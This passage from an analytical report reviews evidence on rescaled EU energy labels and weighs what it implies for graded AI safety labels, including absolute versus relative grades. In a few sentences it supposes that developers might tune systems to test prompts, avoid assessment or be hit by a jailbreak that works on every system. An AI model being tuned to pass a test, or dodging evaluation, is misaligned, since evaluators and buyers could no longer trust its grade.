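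Danish sales data seem to contradict the finding. *Awareness and Impact of Energy Labels on Purchases of Household Appliances* (Barahona-Varon, Doganoglu and Grzybowski, 2024) summarises a study by Bjerregaard and Møller of refrigerators and freezers sold between 2005 and 2017. Sales of efficient models rose by 55% after the EU announced the A+++ label. When the label took effect, sales of efficient models rose by 42% and online sales of inefficient models fell by 45%.

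Both findings could be right, because Heinzle and Wüstenhagen compared plus grades with an A-to-G scale, whereas Danish shoppers went from a crowded label to one with an extra grade at the top. Adding a grade may work better than leaving a label crowded but worse than rescaling it. The EU was also tightening its minimum standards in those years, which would have reduced sales of inefficient models under any label.

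### The same refrigerator as an A+++ or a B

Faure and colleagues tested the rescaling itself in a survey of 1,099 Germans aged 18 to 65, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They ran the survey in July and August 2018, more than two years before the new labels reached shops. Participants imagined that their refrigerator had broken down and, six times, had to choose one of two replacements. The refrigerators varied in size, grade, warranty, customer rating and price (€250 to €850).

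The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups of about 366. One group saw refrigerators graded A+++, A++ or A+. Another saw the same refrigerators graded B, E or G, because the EU meant to leave grade A empty at first. The third saw both labels on every refrigerator and was told which old grade matched which new one.

| | Old label | New label | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
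| Premium for the best over the worst | €331 | €564 | €331 |
| Premium for the middle over the worst | €116 | €116 | €116 |
| Predicted share of the best | 37% | 53% | 37% |
| Predicted share of the middle | 31% | 26% | 31% |
| Predicted share of the worst | 32% | 22% | 32% |

The shares are predictions for a market where the three refrigerators cost €344, €518 and €694, the average German prices in 2017, and are otherwise identical. The best costs €350 more than the worst, which is slightly more than the average participant would pay for the upgrade under the old label but much less than they would pay under the new one.

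The results barely changed when the researchers looked only at the quarter of participants who planned to replace their refrigerator within three years, or when they excluded people who had rushed through the survey. An earlier experiment behind the EU's 2015 proposal supports the same conclusion. According to *Exploring the effect of energy labels on consumer shopping decisions* (Jones, Schein and colleagues, 2023), people in that experiment chose efficient products more often with an A-to-G scale than with the A+++ label or either of two numerical scales.

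The effect in shops was probably smaller than in the survey, however, because the survey turned every A+++ into a B. In reality, an A+++ could become anything from a B to an F. Few shoppers in 2021 could choose between a B and a G.

### Why only the best refrigerator gained

Faure and colleagues offer three explanations for their result. The new letters were further apart, the colours now ran from green to red, and the worst refrigerator was now labelled as one of the worst. They didn't test these separately, but the premium for the middle refrigerator is some evidence about which ones mattered.

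If wider gaps between letters drove the result, the middle refrigerator's premium over the worst should also have risen, because its lead grew from one letter (A++ over A+) to two (E over G). The estimated premium rose by about €36, but this could easily be chance, so the table gives the same figure for every group. The published estimates imply a 95% interval from about −€33 to €104 for the change. If the premium had doubled along with the number of letters, it would have risen by €116, just outside that interval.

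An explanation based on the worst refrigerator's G label has the same problem. If the G had put people off that refrigerator, the B and E models should both have become more attractive by comparison, but only the B clearly did.

Colour fits the results better if people mainly check whether a product is green. All three refrigerators were green on the old label, but on the new one only the best was green, while the E was yellow and the G red. In the 2011 interviews on the A+++ label, most people said they would buy only from the green part of the scale. But every participant in the 2018 survey was told what green and red meant before choosing, which may have made them pay more attention to colour than they would in a shop.

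A better test would show one group of buyers the new letters in a single colour and another group the new colours with adjacent letters. If the letters alone had no effect, resetting the grades on an AI label while still printing most of them in green would do little to change what buyers choose.

The result for people who saw both labels complicates all three explanations. They could see the wide gap, the red and the G, yet they paid no more for the best refrigerator than people who saw only the old label. Faure and colleagues suggest that this group dismissed the inconsistent information. The reassuring green A+ may also have offset the red G beside it.

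Participants also rated how much they had considered each feature, and those who saw the new label didn't report paying more attention to it. This doesn't fit well with Heinzle and Wüstenhagen's conclusion that the scale changes how important efficiency seems. The new label may have changed which refrigerator looked good without making people care more about energy.

### What happened to sales in 2021

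Once the new labels were in shops, researchers could look at real purchases. *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions* (Böning, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) presented preliminary results for about 1,100 refrigerator and freezer models, using data from nine online retailers in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy.

The study compared sales in the six months before the switch with six months after it, leaving out a 12-week transition. It counted only models on sale in both periods, so that new products wouldn't distort the result. The share of purchases going to models graded F or G on the new scale fell by about 10 percentage points. The shares going to models graded E and to those graded A to D seemed to rise, but neither change was statistically significant.

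This design has no comparison group, since every retailer switched at the same time. Pandemic lockdowns may have changed who was shopping online, and the data don't record which label a buyer saw. The statistical test treats retailers as the independent units, and with only nine of them, the true uncertainty could be larger than reported.

Comparing models that had the old A++ grade is cleaner, because many became an E and many others an F. If two refrigerators had shared a letter for years, and sales of one dropped when it became an F and the other an E, the label would be a likely cause. Even then, buyers might be responding to the electricity figure, which also changed with the new test. Böning and colleagues list this problem as future work.

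In *How Effective are Energy Labels?*, a 2025 University of Warsaw working paper, Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven analyzed monthly refrigerator sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022, using data from retailers that account for about 87% of the market. From March 2021 to December 2022, the average electricity use of refrigerators sold fell by between 3.1% in France and 7.3% in Belgium. After adjustment for size and other features, the falls were between 3.3% and 4.2%.

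Those falls can't all be credited to the label, because stricter minimum standards took effect on the same day, electricity prices rose, and manufacturers kept improving their products. So Doganoglu and colleagues built a demand model to estimate from sales and prices how much buyers value each feature. The table gives the model's estimates of what people would pay for a better grade.

| Country | A+++ over A+, old label | C over G, new label |
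|---|---|---|
| Belgium | €225 | €407 |
| France | €232 | €367 |
| Germany | €297 | €525 |
| Poland | €440 | €410 |

The German figures are close to the €331 and €564 in the survey, although the survey's best refrigerator was a B and the market's was a C. The two columns compare different sets of refrigerators. In Germany, the best old grade saved €362 of electricity over 15 years compared with the worst, and the best new grade saved €463, so some of the extra €228 that people would pay could reflect the larger saving. This can't explain the Belgian result, where the premium rose even though the saving halved. In Poland, the premium fell slightly.

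To isolate the label's effect, Doganoglu and colleagues simulated how people would have chosen among the refrigerators on sale in February 2021, the last month of the old label, if those refrigerators had carried the new one. In the simulation, the average electricity use of the chosen refrigerators fell by 2.2% in Germany, 1.9% in Poland, 1.8% in Belgium and 0.7% in France. The German fall is about 4.5 kilowatt-hours a year per refrigerator, which saves roughly €1.40 at the 2020 household price of about 31.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

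The French result is the least certain because the researchers had to drop shops' own brands, which often lacked label data, and were left with only 64% of French sales.

The simulation also assumes that people know the average running cost of each grade and take some fraction of it into account. In Belgium that fraction rose from 34% under the old label to 47% under the new one. The changes in the other three countries were too small to distinguish from chance, if the estimates are independent. Most of the simulated saving outside Belgium therefore probably comes from giving different letters to refrigerators that once shared an A++. The model does not account for buyers who dislike the color red on a label or want to own the best-rated refrigerator.

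An earlier draft, *The Impact of the New EU Energy Label 2021 on Energy Consumption* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025), shows how much such choices matter. It used the same sales data but let people respond to the letters themselves. In its simulation of a return to the old label in December 2022, the average refrigerator sold would have used 4.5% more electricity in Belgium but 4.3% less in Poland. The draft therefore found that the new label had made Polish purchases worse, while the revised paper finds that it improved them. The direction of the effect in Belgium and Germany is more reliable than its size, but the Polish result is not reliable.

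### How a ten-point shift saves so little electricity

A 10-point drop in F and G purchases is consistent with a 2% cut in electricity use. Estimates in the earlier Warsaw draft imply that an E refrigerator uses about 17% less electricity than a comparable F, so if one buyer in ten switches from an F to an E, average consumption falls by a little under 2%.

The Warsaw paper also reports that the combined market share of F and G is 6 to 10 points lower in its simulation than in actual sales, which seems to match Böning and colleagues' result. But the simulation is for February and the sales are from March 2021, when the new label already applied, so the gap is not a clean measure of the label's effect. The simulated change in electricity use is better evidence.

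Buyers turned away from the worst products in both the survey and the sales data. The best products gained 16 points in the survey but showed no clear gain in shops, probably largely because few were available to buy. Only 34 of the roughly 1,100 relabelled or new models in Böning and colleagues' data were graded A to C, and refrigerators graded C made up about 5% of German refrigerator sales in March 2021.

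Leaving the top grades empty gives manufacturers something to aim for, but the drawback is that most buyers are meanwhile choosing between an E and an F. If an AI label started with an empty A and one system in B, its main early effect would likewise be to steer people away from the bottom grades.

Doganoglu and colleagues also simulated other policies. Replacing every F and G refrigerator with an E version would cut average electricity use by 9.6% to 15.5%, but raise prices by 6.4% to 9.4%. Taxing inefficient models and subsidising efficient ones enough to offset the running costs buyers ignore would cut electricity use by 1.8% to 4.7%. On these figures, the new label saves much less electricity than a ban on the worst products would, but it costs buyers almost nothing.

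### Manufacturers aim for the boundaries

These estimates all hold the products fixed, so they miss any effect on what manufacturers make. Kesselring (2025), in *Energy labels in the European Union*, studied washing machines near the label's grade boundaries. A machine just inside a grade uses almost the same electricity as one just outside it, so manufacturers would gain nothing from moving a machine just inside a better grade if buyers compared electricity figures. But sales were heavily concentrated around the boundaries, which suggests that buyers notice the letter grade and overlook the electricity figure.

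Manufacturers adjusted existing machines to reach a better grade, and a new cluster of products formed at the threshold for the highest grade. Kesselring found no evidence that buyers paid extra for the greener machines and argues that competition kept prices down. This is consistent with the large premiums in the refrigerator studies, because someone willing to pay €300 more for a better grade may not have to if several manufacturers offer it.

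The study is about grade boundaries in general, so it doesn't measure the effect of rescaling. But it suggests that moving the boundaries gives manufacturers new targets, and the resulting redesigns could save more energy than the change in buyers' choices. It also helps explain why washing machines filled the new A grade so quickly.

AI developers would have the same incentive. If an A rating required a violation rate of 1% or less, a developer at 1.1% would have a strong reason to improve slightly, while one at 0.9% would have little reason to keep improving. A stricter boundary would give developers a reason to improve again, but some might meet it by tuning to the test.

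### Running costs instead of grades

One experiment casts doubt on whether the letters have much effect on what people buy. *How effective is the European Union energy label?* (Andor, Gerster and Götte, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which participants' choices had real consequences for them. Some participants got no energy information, some saw the EU label, and others saw the product's lifetime running cost. The EU label didn't raise demand for efficient products compared with no information, but showing the lifetime cost raised willingness to pay considerably.

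This seriously challenges the surveys, in which people said they would pay hundreds of euros for a better letter. It also contrasts with a 2024 Eurobarometer poll, cited by the European Commission, in which 75% of people said the label directly influences what they buy. People may overestimate the label's influence, or give the answer they think they should.

The trial came out two years before the switch, though, so it is evidence only about the old, crowded EU label. A rescaled label might help even if that one did nothing. The trial's result is also hard to reconcile with Kesselring's finding, since manufacturers would have little reason to aim for the grade boundaries if nobody responded to the grades. But retailers and governments might respond even where shoppers don't, for example by stocking or subsidising only the better grades.

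Other studies support showing costs. In a choice experiment with about 5,000 households, Andor, Gerster and Sommer (2016, *Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*) found that adding the annual running cost to the EU label led people to choose more efficient products. Jones and colleagues at the Behavioural Insights Team tested a similar change for the British government in autumn 2021. They showed 3,044 people either the usual label or one that replaced the annual electricity figure with the product's lifetime running cost and average lifespan. The new label increased choices of the more efficient product by 5% to 14%, depending on the type of product. These choices were hypothetical too.

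The labels in both experiments kept their grades, so the results show that a cost figure is a useful addition, but not that it could replace the letters. When Jones and colleagues interviewed ten people, many said they didn't understand kilowatt-hours but found the A-to-G scale useful. An Italian field experiment cited by Faure and colleagues found that people made almost optimal choices from the letters alone.

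Unlike a grade, a running cost never needs rescaling. If every refrigerator on sale improves, the costs fall and the differences between them remain visible. But a printed cost goes out of date when electricity prices change, and it can be wrong for a household that pays an unusual rate. Jones and colleagues list price changes as an obstacle to using running-cost labels.

For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a running cost would be the number of unsafe responses a buyer should expect each month. In the invented example, a large service would see from that number that Systems 1 and 8 differ greatly even though both have an A, while a small office would see that it could reasonably choose the cheaper one. But the number would depend on a guess about how often real requests resemble the test, and unlike a running cost, it wouldn't be in money.

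### Old and new labels side by side

Faure and colleagues concluded from their result with both labels that any period in which shoppers see the two scales should be as short as possible. The European Commission's 2026 proposal would instead let shops sell products with old labels for 12 months after a switch.

The survey's participants saw two labels on each refrigerator, and both scales put the refrigerators in the same order, so someone who ignored one label could still identify the best product. Under the proposal, each unit in a shop would have either the old label or the new one, and a buyer who picked an old A over a new B could end up with the less efficient product. The survey didn't test that situation. It found that showing both labels was no better than keeping the old one, but mixed labels in a shop could be worse than either.

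Old stock would gradually sell out, though, so by the end of the year many shoppers would see few or no old labels, while everyone in the survey's third group saw two labels on every product.

The 2011 study of the A+++ label mixed two scales across televisions, one starting at A and the other at A+, and people had no clear difficulty. But an A meant the same thing on both scales. After a rescaling, the same letter stands for two different levels of efficiency, which makes products harder to compare.

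The 2021 switch might provide a better test. Böning and colleagues used archived web pages to find that retailers took another 8 to 12 weeks to put the new labels on about 75% of models. They left those weeks out of their analysis, but comparing fast and slow retailers during that period could show whether mixed labels led people to buy worse products.

Until someone does this, we can only guess how much of the new scale's benefit is lost while old and new labels overlap. Suppose shoppers who see any old labels get no benefit from the new scale, and the share of such shoppers falls steadily from 100% to zero over 12 months. Half a year's worth of the benefit would then be lost. That is 5% of the total for a scale that lasts ten years, but about 12.5% for one that fills up in four, as the washing-machine scale did. The ten invented AI systems crowded into the top grade in two years, so the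 same overlap would lose 25% of the benefit. But AI systems have no boxed stock in warehouses, so the owner of an AI label could change every published grade on the same day.

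## Does rescaling weaken buyers' trust in a label?

Rescaling doesn't appear to have weakened buyers' trust in the EU energy label, although nobody seems to have measured this directly. About as many Europeans said the label influenced their purchases in 2024 as in 2019, when the plus grades were still in use. In a German survey a year after the switch, 72% of people said the label showed energy use reliably. Many buyers misread the new grades, but this seems to have hurt the downgraded products more than the label. There is almost no evidence about how people react when a grade on an AI label changes.

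### Four things that surveys mix up

A buyer can recognise a label without understanding it, understand it without using it, and use it without fully believing it. For example, someone may know that a C is the third-best of seven grades and still suspect the manufacturer of cheating on the test. Belief is the closest of the four to trust, because it means accepting that the label's grades are accurate.

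People who quote surveys often fail to separate these measures. BEUC's *EU updates energy labelling rules* (2026) cites Eurobarometer, the EU's public opinion survey, for the claim that 93% of consumers recognise the energy label and 75% use it. But the 93% comes from the European Commission's summary of the 2019 results (2019), and the 75% comes from Eurobarometer's *Europeans' attitudes towards EU energy policy* (2024), five years later.

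Eurobarometer reports that the share of Europeans influenced by the label rose by one point between 2019 and 2024, to 75%, which puts the 2019 figure at 74%. The 2019 summary gives 79%, which would mean a four-point fall. That figure probably covers only the 93% of people who recognised the label, since 79% of 93% is about 73.5%.

The European Commission's 2026 report draws partly on a survey of 20,073 people in ten EU countries who had bought at least one labelled product in the previous two years. Stasiuk and Maison surveyed 1,054 people in Poland in October 2021 for *The Influence of New and Old Energy Labels on Consumer Judgements* (2022). *Konsumenten vertrauen auf Energieeffizienz-Label* (2022) reports a survey of 1,000 people that the market research company GfK ran in Germany in February 2022.

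| What the question measures | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | EU public, 2019 | 93% recognised the label |
| Understanding, by their own account | Recent buyers in ten EU countries | Over 90% found the label easy or very easy to understand |
| Understanding, when tested | Polish public, 2021 | 40% didn't know what a C meant, and 19% thought it meant low efficiency |
| Using | EU public, 2024 | 75% said the label had influenced a purchase |
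| Using | Recent buyers of kitchen and laundry appliances who saw the label | About 90% said they had used it |
| Believing | German public, 2022 | 72% said the label showed energy use reliably |

### No sign of a collapse

Every EU country switched to the new labels on the same day. According to Eurobarometer, the label's reported influence rose in 12 countries between 2019 and 2024, fell in 11 and stayed the same in four. The largest rises were 13 points, in Romania and Malta, and the largest fall was 8 points, in Portugal. If the change had badly damaged the label, its reported influence should have fallen almost everywhere.

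This comparison has two weaknesses. The 2024 question asked about the previous five years, so some respondents were probably thinking of appliances they had bought under the old label. Energy prices also rose sharply in 2022. Half of all respondents said the label had influenced them mainly because they wanted to save energy and money, so higher bills could have kept people using the label even if they trusted it less.

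The Commission's 90% leaves out buyers who never noticed the label, which makes the result look better. The figure was about 70% among buyers of televisions and monitors. In Britain, which made the same change of scale, Jones and colleagues found only moderate confidence in understanding the labels, and almost all of their ten interviewees said they didn't focus on labels when deciding what to buy.

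Being well known doesn't make a label influential either. Barahona-Varon and colleagues analysed the answers of 27,438 people in the 2019 Eurobarometer and found that in some countries even very high awareness of a label added little to its influence on purchases. Buyers can also care about efficiency without relying on the label's grade. In Euroconsumers' *EPREL survey finds strong demand for smarter energy labels* (2025), energy use was the most important consideration for people buying large household appliances, but the survey didn't measure whether they believed the grades.

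People don't reliably report how well they understand a label. In the Polish survey, 74% said they knew the new label. When the researchers asked these same people what a C meant, 31% said they didn't know and 20% said it meant low efficiency. At the time, a C was one of the best grades a refrigerator could have. Poles have had years to learn the scale since then, but many of the people in the Commission's 90% could still misread it. In their study of the A+++ label, published in 2013, Waide and colleagues gave people a harder test, asking them to rank products.

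GfK's 72% is the only direct figure on belief. GfK compares it with a 2019 survey in which 28% of Germans trusted companies to tell the truth and 19% trusted their environmental claims, and concludes that consumers have accepted the new scale well. But people may always have trusted an official label more than a company's own claims. Without answers to the same question from 2019 or 2020, we can't tell whether 72% is a rise or a fall.

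GfK also found that only 37% of people understood the change to the label. Even if all of them trusted it, another 35% of the sample trusted it without understanding the change. Trust in the label evidently doesn't depend on understanding how it was rescaled.

No survey seems to have asked buyers the same question about how much they believe the labels before and after the switch. Researchers could still do this with ovens and air conditioners, which don't have their new labels yet. They could survey people now and again after the change, using washing machines, which already have the new scale, as a comparison.

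### When a top grade becomes a middling one

The main worry about rescaling is that it looks arbitrary. When an unchanged appliance drops from A+++ to C, a buyer may wonder why they should trust the new grade more than the old one. The 2021 change was abrupt. In GfK's sales data, 86.4% of washing machines sold in 2020 had the top grade, A+++, while only 18.6% of those sold in 2021 had an A. Under the law, the new A was supposed to start empty, so even 18.6% was more than intended. The share with an A was below 1% for refrigerators and dishwashers.

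Many buyers had no explanation for the drop. *Repräsentative Befragung zum Thema EU-Energielabel* (2021), from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reports a telephone survey of 1,024 people conducted five months after the switch. Of those surveyed, 47% hadn't heard of the new label, and 76% didn't know of the national information campaign. The pandemic had closed many of the advice centres that were supposed to hand out the leaflets.

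The survey also suggests that explaining the change helps. After hearing what had changed, 63% of respondents called it sensible to drop the plus grades. But 39% still wanted to know more about why those grades were dropped and why the former top models were now rated B to E. It is easy to call a change sensible in a telephone interview, and some respondents might have been less forgiving if the change had affected an appliance they had just bought.

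Stasiuk and Maison's survey included an experiment on the downgrade. Everyone saw the same refrigerator on a shop's web page, but the researchers randomly showed each person either an old grade (A+++ or A) or a new one (C or F). The main analysis covered the 734 people who said they paid attention to energy labels and knew the new one. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the refrigerator's efficiency at 1.7 on average with an old grade and 1.3 with a new one.

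This result is bad for manufacturers, but it isn't evidence of distrust. People seem to have taken a C at face value, as worse than an A+++, without realising that the scale had become stricter. If they had stopped believing the letters, they would have ignored them. The 131 people who said they paid no attention to labels rated the refrigerator about the same whatever its grade, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

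Stasiuk and Maison recommend showing the old grade beside the new one for a while. Beck and Özçaglar Toulouse tested this in *Assessing the impact of energy labels on attitude and behavioral intention*. They showed 994 French consumers a refrigerator, television or dryer with the old label, the new one, both or neither. The new label made products seem less ecological and lowered people's intention to buy them. Adding the old label reduced these effects.

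The French study measured what people thought of a product, while the German refrigerator survey measured how much more they would pay for the best refrigerator than for the worst. So their results are compatible, even though showing both labels wiped out the gain from the new scale in the German survey. An old A+++ beside a new B reassures buyers about a good refrigerator, but an old A+ beside a new G also reassures them about a bad one. Showing both grades therefore protects products' reputations but weakens the distinctions that the rescaling was supposed to restore.

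Some shops mixed the two scales by accident. In April 2022, more than a year after the switch, Euroconsumers reported that 45% of 128 shops and websites checked in Spain still displayed old labels. In Belgium, 80% of devices checked had the correct new label. The same machine could have been labelled A+++ in one shop and C in another.

### When every product is excellent

Leaving a crowded scale alone can also damage trust. BEUC (2017) recalls that consumer organisations opposed the plus grades partly because these grades risked undermining the label's value. Someone who bought an A+ refrigerator in 2015 and later learned that A+ was the lowest grade on sale would have good reason to feel misled, even though nobody had moved a grade boundary.

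The evidence that crowding weakens buyers' trust in a label is no better than the evidence that rescaling does. In 2019 the refrigerator label had been crowded for years, yet 93% of Europeans recognised the energy label and about 74% said it had influenced a purchase. People later reported using the rescaled label about as much as they had reported using the crowded one.

These answers may not reveal a loss of trust, because people may keep telling interviewers that a label matters to them long after it has stopped affecting what they buy. In the randomised trial with real purchases described in the previous section, the old label didn't raise demand for efficient products.

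Confusion about a new scale should fade as people learn it, but a scale that is crowded at the top becomes less informative each time products improve. The risk to trust is therefore a weak reason to avoid rescaling, though it does mean the change should be explained properly.

### Nursing homes and Nutri-Score

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars. In February 2015 it made the higher ratings harder to earn and began to factor in how often homes gave residents antipsychotic drugs. Many homes lost stars overnight, although their care had not changed.

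To nursing homes that lost a star, the rescaling was an arbitrary downgrade. But families also had reason to doubt the old ratings, because many homes had earned four or five stars, partly from self-reported figures. Most families look at the stars only when a relative needs a home, and few would have known a home's rating from a year earlier. Rescaling may do little harm to trust when most readers are seeing the label for the first time.

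Nutri-Score's recent revision caused a different problem. The new formula is stricter about sugar and salt, and it treats milk drinks and plant-based drinks as drinks instead of foods, which lowered many of their grades. Danone objected to the comparison with soft drinks and took the label off its drinkable yogurts and plant-based drinks.

Star ratings are compulsory for nursing homes that want payments from the US government's health programmes, as is the energy label in the EU. Nutri-Score is voluntary, so a company can respond to a worse grade by removing the label. Shoppers then lose the information on the products whose grades have fallen, and the remaining grades may make the market look better than it is, as with AILuminate's opt-outs.

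Neither case settles whether the public trusted the ratings less afterwards. A company's withdrawal shows that it disliked its new grade, and shoppers might even take a company's protests as a sign that the stricter label was working.

### Grades that turn out to be wrong

Buyers' trust in a label is useful only if the grades are accurate, and the accuracy of the energy label's grades is uncertain. Manufacturers declare most grades themselves, and national inspectors check a small number. The European Commission reports that inspectors from 24 countries had 265 products tested in laboratories, and 43% of those products had energy performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance.

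The 43% figure can't be assumed to hold for all labels, because the inspectors chose products they suspected. PROSAFE, the inspectors' organisation that published the results, warns that they don't give a statistically valid picture of the market. If the inspectors had picked their sample from the most suspicious tenth of products, and every other label was accurate, only 4.3% of all labels would be wrong.

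The results also provide little evidence about rescaling. The project covered air conditioners, lighting, tumble dryers, water heaters, space heaters and ventilation units, and four of those six groups still don't have rescaled labels.

The same project found far more problems with paperwork and display. In shops, 82% of the products checked had some fault in the label display, the declaration of conformity or the technical documents, and online 97% did. Missing documents make a grade harder to check, though the grade may still be correct.

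Checking more grades would be expensive. A laboratory test usually costs between €1,000 and €10,000 per model, and the EU's database holds about two million models. Testing each one once would cost at least €2 billion, whereas the EU spent a little over €20 million to support inspections and related work between 2017 and 2024.

Buyers may not notice how little checking is done. In 2025 the Commission began legal proceedings against Portugal and Romania for reporting no in-depth checks in 2023. The label's reported influence had fallen most in Portugal and risen most in Romania and Malta. Two countries prove little, but Romania's case suggests that people can rely more on a label while inspectors do little to verify it. A scandal over false grades could then damage trust much more than a rescaling would.

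Rescaling can give manufacturers more reason to overstate their products' performance. When few products qualify for the top grades, a higher grade is worth more to a manufacturer, so one whose machine falls just short gains more from a generous measurement. Label owners might therefore do well to focus laboratory tests on products that barely qualify for their new grade.

### How people respond to AI labels

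Research on AI labels is at an early stage. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and showed them labels for two image-recognition models. The labels were based on the EU energy label. The interviewees' trust depended most on how usable the label was and how credible they found the body behind it. They disagreed about whether developers should be able to certify their own systems.

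One interviewee compared the label to those on washing machines and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". A simple design can't ensure that the label is accurate. The sample of 16 was small and came largely from the researchers' own networks, and five interviewees had worked with at least one of the researchers. The interviews are therefore better for identifying people's worries than for estimating how common those worries are.

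Fischer and colleagues cite one study in which trust seals increased trust in AI and another that found no evidence of an increase. Seals may matter most for systems people find moderately trustworthy and have little effect on those they already trust or distrust strongly, which could explain the conflicting results. If so, the same downgrade could hurt a little-known chatbot more than a famous one.

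Labels can also affect how good an AI system seems in use. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people chose between a large language model and a smaller, more efficient one. Telling people about energy use multiplied the odds of choosing the small model by more than 12. For example, if 20% would have chosen it without the information, a twelvefold increase in the odds would raise that share to 75%.

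But the people who chose the small model were less satisfied with it and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning that people's expectations affected their experience. Since participants chose their own model, some of the gap could instead come from differences between the two groups. If expectations matter this much, a chatbot whose grade drops from an A to a C might seem worse to its users even if its answers are the same.

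Rescaling could weaken trust in labels more for AI than for appliances. Refrigerator owners have little reason to look at the label again after buying, but a chatbot's users may see its grade fall while they still rely on it every day. They would compare the new grade with the old one, which few families do when choosing a nursing home.

Neither the interviews nor the energy experiment tested what happens when a grade changes. A simple test could use the hypothetical model from the AILuminate section, which drops from Very Good to Fair even though it still gives the same 96 unsafe responses. Researchers could show some users only the new grade, and show others the unchanged violation rate and the stricter reference as well. They could then ask both groups whether the chatbot had become less safe and, separately, whether they believed the label.

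## Should grades be set against a fixed standard or against competing systems?

An AI safety label should set its grades against a fixed standard and show any comparison with rivals separately. An absolute grade shows whether a system is safe enough, whereas a relative grade shows only whether it is safer than the alternatives. Relative grades can stay the same when every system gets worse, which is more dangerous than absolute grades crowding at the top when every system improves. The best-known theory of grading also favours absolute grades, under conditions that AI tests only partly meet. A fixed standard may still need tightening, because the number of unsafe responses depends on how much people use a system as well as how often it fails.

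### Five systems under both kinds of grade

The table grades five invented systems both ways. The absolute grades use the boundaries from the first section: 1% for an A, 3% for a B, 6% for a C and 12% for a D. The relative grades follow rank, so the system with the lowest violation rate gets an A and the one with the highest gets an E.

| System | Year 1 rate | Absolute | Relative | Year 2 rate | Absolute | Relative |
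|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.9% | A | A | 0.1% | A | A |
| W | 2.5% | B | B | 0.3% | A | B |
| X | 5% | C | C | 0.5% | A | C |
| Y | 10% | D | D | 0.8% | A | D |
| Z | 18% | E | E | 0.9% | A | E |

By year 2 all five systems have an absolute A, and only the relative grades still show that System V is the safest. But System Z has a relative E in both years, even though by year 2 it is as safe as V was in year 1, when V had an A.

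Suppose the two years had come in the opposite order. Every system would give at least eight times as many unsafe responses as before, and four of the five would lose their absolute A, but no relative grade would change. Such a decline could happen if all developers loosened their safeguards to please users, or if a new jailbreak worked on every system. A grade based on a ratio to a reference system has the same weakness if the owner keeps re-measuring the reference and it gets worse along with the rest.

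Ranking also exaggerates small gaps. On a test of 1,000 prompts, Systems Y and Z would give eight and nine unsafe responses in year 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance, yet one gets a D and the other an E.

Relative grades also depend on which other systems take part. If Z's developer withdrew it, Y would get the E without having changed. A developer could raise its main product's grade by submitting a few poor systems. Neither action would affect an absolute grade.

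A hospital that could do without a chatbot first needs to know whether any of the five chatbots is safe enough, which a ranking doesn't show. The ranking is more useful to an office that has already decided to buy one and would accept any of them.

### What exam theory says about effort

Economists have studied grades both as a way to motivate people and as a way to inform others, according to the literature review in *Degrading the Grade* (2026). *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) examines motivation. In its model, students choose how hard to work, luck also affects their scores, and they care mainly about their rank in the class.

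*Grading exams* finds that if students care mainly about their class rank, letter grades often motivate them better than exact marks. When abilities differ widely, the best absolute scheme in its model is always coarse, and it awards fewer As than there are top students.

In a hypothetical case with two developers, the stronger one has a violation rate of about 0.5% if it makes little effort and 0.1% if it works hard. The weaker one's rates are 4% and 1.5%. If a label prints the exact rates, the stronger developer ranks first however hard either of them works, so neither can improve its rank by working harder.

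Suppose instead that the label gives an A up to 0.2%, a B up to 2% and a C above that. If the stronger developer makes little effort, it gets only a B and may have to share that grade with its rival, but hard work will usually earn it an A. The weaker developer now also has a reason to work hard, because the stronger one will sometimes miss the A through bad luck, and the two will then tie on a B.

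Dubey and Geanakoplos also proved that absolute grading motivates students better than grading on a curve, provided that the students' scores are independent, meaning that one student's luck is not linked to another's.

AI tests don't fully meet that condition, because the systems answer the same prompts and are scored by the same judges. A stricter judge would raise every measured rate at once. Fixed boundaries would then lower the grades of developers who had done nothing wrong, while a ranking would barely change. The proof doesn't cover this case, but it also doesn't show that a curve would be better. An owner can avoid much of this problem by keeping the prompts and judges stable.

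Students in the model have to sit the exam, but AI developers often don't have to be assessed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A developer that expects a B can wait until it has a better version or keep the result private. An A that few can reach may make students work hardest, but it could lead developers to avoid assessment.

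The result therefore applies best to a compulsory test where buyers reward the top system. It applies less well where buyers only want a system that is safe enough, because a developer gains little from beating its rivals once its system has passed. Even in a compulsory test, developers might put some of the extra effort into tuning their systems for the test prompts.

A single scale may also not suit every developer. *Sorting and Grading* (2022) finds that different groups of students may respond best to different grading rules, though mixing the groups under a single rule can increase effort. Similarly, a grade boundary that is hard for a start-up to reach might take a leading laboratory no effort. But with separate scales, two systems with the same violation rate could receive different letter grades, which is a serious drawback for a safety label.

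### When developers can refuse to be graded

In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, unlike the exam model, producers choose whether to apply for certification. Each producer's product has a fixed quality, and certification costs every producer the same. The certifier measures quality perfectly and wants buyers' estimates to be as accurate as possible. Buyers know that weak producers tend not to apply, so they expect less of an uncertified product.

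Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applying costs the equivalent of 20 points. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only producers above 40 apply. A producer at exactly 40 gains 20 points over the uncertified average of 20, which just covers the cost. Buyers know the exact quality of everything above 40, but they can't tell a 5 from a 35.

The certifier could instead give a "pass" to products scoring between 20 and 40 and publish exact scores only above 40. Buyers would then estimate a pass at 30 and an uncertified product at 10. That 20-point gap is enough to make the producers of those middle-scoring products apply. The average squared error in buyers' estimates falls to a quarter of what it was, even though the certifier now withholds some scores.

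Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that publishing every exact score is never the best scheme in this setting. The best scheme is either pass-fail or a mixture like the one above, which they call "honors" grading. Several letter grades can be best when buyers already expect more of some producers than of others. For example, a famous AI company might not apply for a middling grade that an unknown rival would want.

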